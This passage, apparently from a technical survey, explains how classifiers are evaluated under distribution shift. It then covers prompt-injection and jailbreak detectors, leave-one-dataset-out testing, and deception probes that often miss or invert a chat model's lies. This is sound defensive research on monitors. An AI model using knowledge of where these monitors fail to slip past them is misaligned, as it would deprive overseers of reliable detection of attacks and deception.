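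A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds on a validation set that used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data. The F1 was 24.4 for confidence alone, 24.9 for a novelty score alone and 26.0 for both, so a small gain remained, at least for this one pair of scores. The best thresholds for the test data would have given 31.9 with both scores, so choosing thresholds on a different kind of unfamiliar data lowered the F1 by 5.9 points, several times the gain from adding the second score.

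## Measuring accuracy lost under distribution shift

A robust classifier, unlike an OOD detector, must keep classifying inputs correctly when the data change. Evaluators measure robustness by testing a classifier on data like its training data (familiar accuracy) and on data with the same classes but a different source or appearance (shifted accuracy). Several measures summarise the loss in accuracy, and which classifier appears more robust can depend on the measure.

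### Drops and relative errors

The absolute drop is a classifier's accuracy on familiar data minus its accuracy on shifted data. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the accuracy on familiar data. A third measure compares the classifier's errors with those of a fixed reference model. The table applies all three measures to invented classifiers.

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q | Reference |
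|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Shifted accuracy | 72% | 45% | 30% |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| Relative drop | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Shifted error ÷ reference's shifted error | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Rise in error ÷ reference's rise in error | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |

Q is more robust than P by absolute drop and by rise in error, but less robust by the other two measures. The absolute drop favours weak classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose, and a classifier that guesses at random has no drop.

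A reported percentage drop in accuracy can be ambiguous. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blurring reduces one model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. Without more context, this could mean 9.4 percentage points or 9.4% of the original accuracy.

Both kinds of drop are also net figures, with newly right answers offsetting newly wrong ones. If a change to 2,000 test images turns 100 of 1,000 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, the absolute drop is only 3 points. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, therefore compare the predictions for each image before and after the change. They point out that an answer can also stay right while its confidence falls below the acceptance threshold. A classifier that abstains can thus lose coverage without any drop in accuracy.

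The best-known measure that uses a reference model is the corruption error of ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Their reference is AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each kind of corruption c, with sums over the five severities s:

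CE_c = Σ error of the model ÷ Σ error of AlexNet

Relative CE_c = Σ (error − clean error) of the model ÷ Σ (error − clean error) of AlexNet

The mCE and the relative mCE are averages over all fifteen corruptions, written as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 on both. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rises slightly more from its lower starting point. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs, although someone who needs to classify blurry images would still choose ResNet-50.

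Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes easy and hard corruptions comparable, but an extra error adds more to the score on corruptions where AlexNet made few errors. The relative version is unstable for any corruption that barely changed AlexNet's error rate, because the denominator is close to zero.

### Effective robustness

More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted data too, so a rise in shifted accuracy does not prove that a new training method improves robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness. They test many ordinary models on both datasets, fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy, and measure how far a given model lies above or below it:

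effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted by the line

The relation is straighter if each accuracy p first becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Suppose the fitted line in these units is:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(f / (1 − f)) − 0.63

where f is familiar accuracy and s is shifted accuracy. For a model with f = 0.80, the left side is 1.39 − 0.63 = 0.76, which converts back to s = 0.68. If the model actually scores 72%, its effective robustness is 4 points.

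| Invented model | Familiar | Shifted | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 72% | 68% | +4 points |
| Second | 90% | 80% | 83% | −3 points |
| Third | 60% | 50% | 44% | +6 points |

The second model has the lowest effective robustness but the highest shifted accuracy, so it is the one to deploy. Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training method, but even then it can mislead. If the third model came from applying a special training method to an ordinary model with accuracies of 80% and 68%, the method would have lowered shifted accuracy by 18 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if it improves both effective and relative robustness. In a test on video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average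 relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods meant to improve robustness helped little on newly collected photographs. More training data helped some models by up to about two points, but a network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Robustness to artificial changes also poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

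Artificial corruptions can still help predict which images a given model will get wrong. Wei and colleagues ranked images by the average probability that a classifier gave the right class when the images were corrupted. They then compared the ranking with the classifier's failures on an existing collection of photographs of the same images displayed on a screen. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images ranked as riskiest contained 67% of the failures under mild conditions, compared with 58% when they ranked images by confidence on the clean versions.

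The line also helps check claims about model size. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger versions of one image network had smaller drops in accuracy. But after controlling for accuracy on familiar data, size had a correlation of −0.358 with accuracy on shifted data, so the larger versions did slightly worse than their familiar accuracy predicted.

Models trained on different data are harder to compare, because a test set that is in-distribution for one may not be for another. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes using several in-distribution test sets and predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy on all of them, which means fitting a plane instead of a line.

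### Do the two accuracies move together?

Effective robustness depends on a regular relation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy under distribution shift. The first evidence of this relation came between 2018 and 2020, when researchers built new test sets for well-known benchmarks by repeating the original procedures. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but they ranked in nearly the same order.

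*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. With accuracies plotted on a scale similar to log-odds, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation for one re-creation of CIFAR-10, 99.6% for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks, and training for longer or on more data moved a model along it.

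The line fit some shifts less well. For photographs from new wildlife cameras, it explained only 53.6% of the variation among models trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue samples from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital.

The relation can even reverse if models rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the training data. Suppose a bird classifier that uses only the bird is right on 85% of both familiar and shifted photographs. Another uses only the background and is right on 95% of familiar photographs and 20% of shifted ones. A classifier that uses the background for a random half of the photographs and the bird for the rest would score 90% on familiar photographs and 52.5% on shifted ones. Using the background more often therefore raises accuracy on familiar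 photographs and lowers it on shifted ones.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals of this kind on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of ten networks for between one and ten epochs. For most of the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the results after ten epochs, which may be why earlier studies missed it. The reversal on Camelyon17 was small under ordinary training and became obvious only with a method that deliberately makes classifiers differ. On two of the other datasets, it was clear with standard methods. Where such a reversal occurs, choosing the version of a model with the best accuracy on familiar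 data would miss the version that does best on shifted data.

Noisy labels can also reverse the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on coloured images of digits, where colour was a shortcut for predicting the label. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. They still rose together if training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels.

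Researchers also disagree about what it means when out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy. One reading is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues instead that many benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful, so the linear relation may reflect the benchmark more than the models. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a positive relation over a whole test set can hide coherent subsets where it fails.

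*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT IMES and MIT LIDS, describes how researchers trained thousands of models and searched the shifted data for examples that the models with the best performance on familiar data got wrong, excluding those that were merely difficult. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, despite a high average there. This is possible if a model is only slightly worse on those patients. For example, a model that scores 88% on three quarters of patients and 100% on the rest averages 91%, which beats a model that scores 90% on everyone. A search for failing subsets will always find some by chance, so the finding depends on the subsets having something in common.

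In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) ranked 18 models that answer questions about images twice, first by their errors on questions about random objects and then by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15. With only 18 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to weakly positive, but the result is not compatible with the nearly perfect agreement seen on ImageNetV2.

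Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error from how much it relies on a misleading cue:

predicted error = error on familiar questions + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

Reliance is the extra error that the cue causes, measured by editing familiar images. A model's predicted error is its familiar error plus its reliance multiplied by the share of questions on which the cue misleads. Suppose one model has a familiar error of 10% and a reliance of 0.40, and another has 15% and 0.10. The first model is better if the cue misleads on 10% of questions, with a predicted error of 14% against 16%, but the second is better if the cue misleads on 50%, with 20% against 30%. In tests on two new image collections where the cue misled on most questions, choosing models by this formula instead of by familiar error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. The researchers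 predicted that the formula would also help on a third collection, but it did not.

### Worst-group accuracy

If evaluators know which subgroups a classifier may fail on, they can measure its accuracy on each one separately. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. In the invented example below, one bird classifier relies largely on the background and the other on the bird's shape.

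| Group | Photographs | Relies on background | Relies on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Land birds on land | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 40% | 90% |
| Land birds on water | 50 | 60% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 93.2% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 40% | 90% |

The first classifier has the better average because 90% of the photographs show birds against their usual background. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) describes the same failure, where a model reaches high average accuracy from backgrounds alone. If most waterbirds appeared on land instead, the first classifier's average would fall sharply.

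Worst-group accuracy requires group labels and cannot reveal a failure in a group that nobody has defined. It is also noisy, because the worst group is often small. An accuracy of 40% on 50 photographs has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. Picking the lowest of many groups adds a downward bias. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups with 50 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 83%.

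Worst-group accuracy can be low even when accuracy on shifted data still rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues scored the satellite models by their accuracy in the worst-scoring region, and the linear relationship there was one of the most regular they found.

### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right when an adversary can choose the most damaging change to each one within a set limit. These changes depend on the classifier, unlike those discussed so far. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this worst case with the average case, which corruption tests measure.

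A classifier's accuracy under random changes can be much higher than its accuracy under attack. If the limit allows ten possible changes to each image and exactly one of them fools the classifier, its accuracy is 90% under a randomly chosen change but zero under attack.

In practice, evaluators can't try every possible change, so they use an attack that searches for a damaging one. If the attack tried only three of the ten changes at random, it would succeed on about 30% of images, and the evaluator would report an accuracy of 70%. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new defences have often failed quickly against new attacks. A defence that fails against attacks can still help against small ordinary changes, such as slight blur. Adversarial logit pairing, one of the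 failed defences, made a network change its answer 41% less often under such changes.

High accuracy under natural shift does not imply robustness to attacks either. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares six versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Their average accuracy on three naturally shifted versions of ImageNet ranged from 60% to 67%, but under attack it was 0% for all six. Unlike natural shifts, attacks are designed to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Because all six versions scored zero, the test cannot show whether some would resist a weaker attack better than others, so a report should state the attack's strength with the result.

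### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

All of these measures require labels for the shifted data, which an operator often lacks. Several methods instead estimate accuracy under shift from unlabelled inputs. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and true accuracies.

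The table shows two of the better methods. ATC sets a confidence threshold on familiar data and predicts accuracy as the share of shifted inputs whose confidence is above it. Agreement measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. It needs no labels and often follows a line like the one for accuracy.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
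| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |

The methods predict accuracy well under artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies used, but poorly for the groups on which a model is least accurate. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, blond hair is much more common among women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence then predicts high accuracy for a group in which the models often fail. Mohammad and Younis saw a similar failure when images contained text saying that a visible object was absent. Choosing the most confident model gave accuracy more than 40 points below that of the best model.

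Small or unusual groups do not cause the problem on their own. When Yu and colleagues tested each class of another dataset separately, without a strong shortcut, five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The benchmark's overall averages are somewhat too low because one method's score usually falls as accuracy rises. Its correlation is −0.832 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and leaving that method out raises the average there from 0.75 to 0.92.

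Yu and colleagues prefer rank correlation to R², the share of variation that a straight line explains. In one of their cases, R² was 0.881 even though the predictions ranked the models almost exactly backwards. But rank correlation ignores the size of the errors. If three models have true accuracies of 50%, 55% and 60% and the predictions are 80%, 81% and 82%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is at least 22 points too high. *ALSA* (2025) therefore measures the average gap between predicted and true accuracy. Each of the older methods it tested was off by more than 10 points on at least one dataset.

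Rank correlation also gives equal weight to models that nobody would deploy. On one dataset with changed backgrounds, ATC had a correlation of 0.952 over all models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, another method had a correlation of 0.417 overall but 0.927 among the top eleven. Correlations over ten or so models are imprecise, so Yu and colleagues also count how many of the predicted best models are actually among the best. They found eight of ten in the first case and nine of eleven in the second.

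A high correlation may also be easy to achieve when models' in-distribution and shifted accuracies lie on a line, as on ImageNetV2, because ranking the models by in-distribution accuracy alone gives almost the right order. The benchmark does not include this ranking among its ten methods, so a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNetV2 does not show that a method uses any information from the shifted data.

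## Testing on datasets left out of training

Developers of prompt filters can usually measure accuracy under shift with data they already have, because they train on a pool of public datasets that differ in source, format and labelling rules. They can leave one dataset out of training and test on it to see how the filter handles a new source. The standard practice is instead to test on a random share of prompts held back from the whole pool, which gives much higher scores.

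### Why a random split overstates performance

After a random split, every dataset in the test set is also in the training set, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 office emails, all benign, and 1,000 one-line requests for dangerous instructions, all malicious. A classifier that allows anything with a subject line and blocks everything else would be right on every prompt in a random test split, but it would also allow any email that contained an attack. The subject line is a perfect shortcut here because each dataset contains only one class.

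Real pools contain similar shortcuts. Mosscap consists entirely of attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. In the benchmark used in *When Benchmarks Lie*, each attempt comes after the same instructions to the chatbot, which include the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier can flag all of Mosscap by detecting those instructions, regardless of what the attacker wrote, but it would also flag a harmless question to the same chatbot.

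*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a general guide, warns that even a separate official test set has the same biases as the training data if both come from the same source.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) has five steps:

1. Remove one dataset from the pool, along with any other dataset of the same origin.
2. Train a classifier on the rest, and use only the rest to choose its settings and threshold.
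3. Score every input in the removed dataset.
4. Put the dataset back, remove the next one and train a new classifier, until every dataset has had its turn.
5. Report the result for each dataset before averaging.

Cross-validation also rotates the test data, but over random portions of the pool. A stricter test removes all the datasets that contain one kind of attack. The three tests answer different questions:

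| Test | Kept out of training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | A random fifth of all prompts | How well does the classifier handle more prompts from the same sources? |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One dataset | How well does it handle a new source? |
| Leave-one-category-out | Every dataset with one kind of attack | How well does it handle a new kind of attack? |

The method comes from domain generalisation, the study of how to train models on several sources of data, or domains, so that they work on new ones. Leave-one-domain-out testing was already established in that field, and *When Benchmarks Lie* applies it by treating each dataset of prompts as a domain. The method requires one training run per dataset, which takes minutes for a small probe but could be impractical for a large guard model.

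### How large the gap is

Max Fomin, who wrote *When Benchmarks Lie* in February 2026, works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that existing filters are unreliable. But the paper's main result counts just as much against Fomin's own classifiers.

The benchmark's 18 datasets contain roughly 105,000 prompts, 47% of which are malicious. Fomin merged Mosscap with a small dataset that uses the same instructions to the chatbot, which left 17 datasets and 17 rounds of testing. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. The main classifier is a linear probe that applies logistic regression to a chat model's activations at the end of the user's message.

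| Chat model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points.) On Llama, the probe misranks 4 in every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt in cross-validation, and 88 in every 1,000 on left-out datasets. The AUROCs on left-out datasets may be slightly too high, because Fomin used results on those datasets to help choose which layer of each model to read.

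Six of the datasets have official test sets. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on these, about the same as in cross-validation. The next table compares its accuracy on these test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test set | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and jailbreaks) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
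| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (injections and jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The loss ranges from about 1 to 25 points, and the official test scores poorly predict which datasets will have large losses. The kind of attack is also a poor predictor. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. Results also changed with the underlying chat model. InjecAgent hides instructions in the output of software tools. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. Both probes had a cross-validated AUROC above 0.99.

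Removing whole categories from training lowered average accuracy by another 2.6 points. Most categories changed little, but accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. When only AdvBench is left out, the probe can still learn from similar requests in HarmBench, so leaving out one dataset can be a fairly easy test if a similar dataset remains in training.

Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC of 0.912. This interval is far too narrow to predict performance on a new dataset, because it accounts for variation among prompts but not among datasets. The probe's accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets averages 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If these datasets were a random sample of possible datasets, the average would have a margin of error of about 8 points, and accuracy on any single new dataset would be much less certain.

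### Evidence for shortcuts

To test whether shortcuts were available, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, here 131,072, of which only a few dozen are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable concept.

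This shows that a probe could use the dataset's identity, not that it does. Emails and password attacks differ in content as well as in format, so any good representation would separate them. Fomin therefore also measured how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on a single dataset. If w is the feature's weight after training on all datasets, and w(−i) its weight without dataset i, then:

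retention = the lowest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i

In this invented example with three datasets, both features look equally useful in the full classifier:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with all datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without dataset 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Without dataset 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Without dataset 3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Retention | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Feature B gets nearly all its weight from dataset 3. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were shortcuts on Gemma. Six of the 14 on Llama were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so checking only how well each feature separates the classes would not have identified them as shortcuts.

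The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains password attacks, a feature that correctly recognises them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Logistic regression can also shift weight between two features that carry similar information after a small change in the data. Retention is therefore more useful for finding features to inspect than for proving that a feature is spurious.

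Removing all 14 of these features from the probe also lowered its average AUROC on left-out mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Standard remedies did not close the gap either. Fomin tried seven, which changed performance on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One remedy trains the classifier against a second network that predicts which dataset an example came from, so that the classifier learns to discard clues to the dataset. It gained 0.4 points, but its effects on individual datasets were large and unstable. Giving small datasets more weight made results slightly worse. The best result came from setting Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero.

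Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, the worst result. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks.

Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap either. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points on five mixed datasets, where the label cannot be inferred from the dataset alone. The two classes in a mixed dataset can still differ in incidental ways, for example if different people wrote them.

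In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of shortcuts. They trained probes on one benign and one malicious dataset, and accuracy on held-back prompts from the same two datasets was above 98%. On HarmBench, which the probes had not seen, accuracy ranged from 0% to 30.5% across seven chat models. This is a harsher test than LODO, where the probe learns from many sources. Because accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, a general shift in scores may also account for part of the drop.

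The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions, scoring between 8% and 37% accuracy. When the language model also rephrased these harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases tested, so the probes had evidently relied on phrasing. Simple classifiers that only count words did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, usually with more than 95% accuracy, which shows that the datasets could be separated without any understanding of harm.

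### Pooled and per-dataset AUROC

The main LODO result, 0.912, is a pooled AUROC, which ranks the prompts from all the datasets in one list. It can differ greatly from the AUROC within each dataset. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to one benign and one malicious prompt from each of two datasets:

| | Benign | Malicious | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Second dataset | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
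| Pooled | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.75 |

The ranking within each dataset is perfect. But pooling creates two more pairs, and in one of them the malicious prompt at 0.3 scores lower than the benign prompt at 0.5. Three of the four pairs are right. In general, if AUROC(a, b) compares the malicious prompts of dataset a with the benign prompts of dataset b, then:

pooled AUROC = Σ (a's share of all malicious prompts) × (b's share of all benign prompts) × AUROC(a, b)

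Pooling datasets can also hide failure. For example, a test pool might combine two datasets of equal size, one 90% benign and the other 90% malicious. If a classifier scores everything in the second above everything in the first but ranks at random within each, its AUROC is 0.5 on either dataset and 0.90 on the pool, entirely because it separates the two datasets.

With many datasets, most of the pairs compared in a pooled AUROC contain prompts from two different datasets. Based on the dataset sizes in *When Benchmarks Lie*, only about 2% of the pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt come from the same dataset. In LODO, the two scores in each of the remaining pairs also come from different classifiers, because each dataset has its own round of training. Forman and Scholz describe the same problem in ordinary cross-validation in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*. Pooling scores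 from separately trained classifiers penalises differences in scale, even if each classifier ranks its own test data well. They found that WEKA, a popular software package, pooled the scores in one of its interfaces and averaged the separate AUROCs in another.

The probe's scores shifted between datasets, and the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The AUROC within each of the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, to 0.994 for SafeGuard. So the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 reflects both poor ranking within some datasets and shifts in scores between them. A new threshold can correct only the shifts, and only if the operator knows which source a prompt comes from.

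AUROC can't be computed for a dataset with only one class, which rules out 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a later study from Zenity, instead compares each dataset's attacks with one shared pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUROC for all nine of its datasets that contain attacks, only four of which also contain benign prompts. But the attacks and benign prompts mostly come from different sources, so this AUROC does not show whether a probe can tell a malicious email from an ordinary one.

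David and Fomin used this measure to test a low-compute way of improving probes, which adds a short instruction after the user's message and reads the activations at the end of that instruction. Asking the chat model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC on left-out datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. The study has no cross-validated results, so it is unclear how much this closes the gap between cross-validated and left-out performance.

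Their results also show how averages can mislead. Instructing Llama merely to read the message carefully raised AUROC from 80.0% to 88.7% on Deepset and from 80.9% to 88.4% on HarmBench, but lowered it from 82.8% to 63.4% on Mosscap. The average change across datasets was only −0.4 points. Asking for a classification into "A" or "B" without saying what the labels meant raised Llama's average AUROC by 3.6 points but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 8.4 points.

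### Prompt-injection detectors in four tests

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, from May 2026, uses a simpler design, with one training pool and three fixed tests on other datasets. The training pool contains 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset. The first test combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The second combines injections with benign prompts written to include suspicious words such as "ignore". The third uses only Qualifire, which contains both malicious and benign prompts.

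The table gives macro-F1 averaged over three random splits of the training pool. TF-IDF is a simple method that weights words by how distinctive they are. The embedding model is fixed, with logistic regression on top. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are language models that the researchers fine-tuned for this task.

| Detector | Same sources | Harmful requests | Suspicious benign words | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
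| TF-IDF | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

RoBERTa ranks first of four classifiers on the sources used in training, but third on the test whose benign prompts contain suspicious words. TF-IDF ranks last on the training sources and first on that test. This is weak evidence that TF-IDF's word counts generalise well, because the test's attacks and benign prompts come from two different datasets, and superficial differences in wording may be enough to tell them apart. The test on the training sources is also small, with 149 prompts.

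On Qualifire, thresholds explain part of the change in ranking. RoBERTa has the highest AUROC of the four classifiers, at 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the embedding model and 0.74 for TF-IDF, but its macro-F1 is lower than both of theirs. Its threshold, chosen on familiar data, works poorly on the new prompts.

### Deception probes on ten datasets

Deception probes use a chat model's activations to predict whether it is being deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained such a probe on simple factual statements, using pairs of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on ten datasets of more realistic deception. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, but ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false to 0.374 on questions where the model was under pressure to lie about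 facts it knew.

On those questions, the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the chat model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully anyway, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model departing from its assigned role.

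Probes trained on part of a single dataset and tested on the rest of it had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. This is again a random split within one source, so these probes may have learned whatever else distinguishes honest from deceptive answers in that dataset. Their scores therefore don't establish that the activations contain a clear sign of deception that the general probe fails to find.

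The researchers also tried other training instructions, including 16 pairs that each described one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The pair with the best average on validation data raised the mean AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the test results to choose the best pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. When they chose the best pair using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials. Choosing a probe for a known type of deception therefore seems to help, but 0.797 is an optimistic estimate of the resulting AUROC.

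Moustafa, Feser and Mai found an even wider range with another chat model in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). One probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on a game of persuasion and 0.13 on questions where the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. Reversing its scores would give 0.87 on the second dataset, so the scores did separate honest from deceptive answers, but ranked them in the wrong order. The average of the two figures is 0.49, about the same as guessing, even though the scores were far from random on both datasets.

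### Labels, duplicates and real traffic

A low score on a left-out dataset can result from a difference in what the labels mean. In Fomin's tests, an injection detector from the company ProtectAI caught none of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, probably because it was built to detect injections, and a plain request for dangerous information is not one.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets under one set of rules. Three language models labelled each sample, and human annotators settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed about safety or the type of harm. The researchers then trained guards on seven of the datasets and tested them on the other two.

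Performance still fell on the left-out datasets. The accuracy of one guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, dropped from 89.0% to 81.5%, and its F1 dropped from 91.3% to 36.9%. Unsafe samples were much rarer in the left-out data, which lowers F1 by itself, but the published accuracies and F1 scores together imply that the guard's recall also fell, from at least 84% to at most about 35%. Inconsistent labels therefore cannot explain the whole gap. They may still explain some of it in benchmarks that keep the original labels, so evaluators should read a sample of the apparent errors before attributing them to the classifier.

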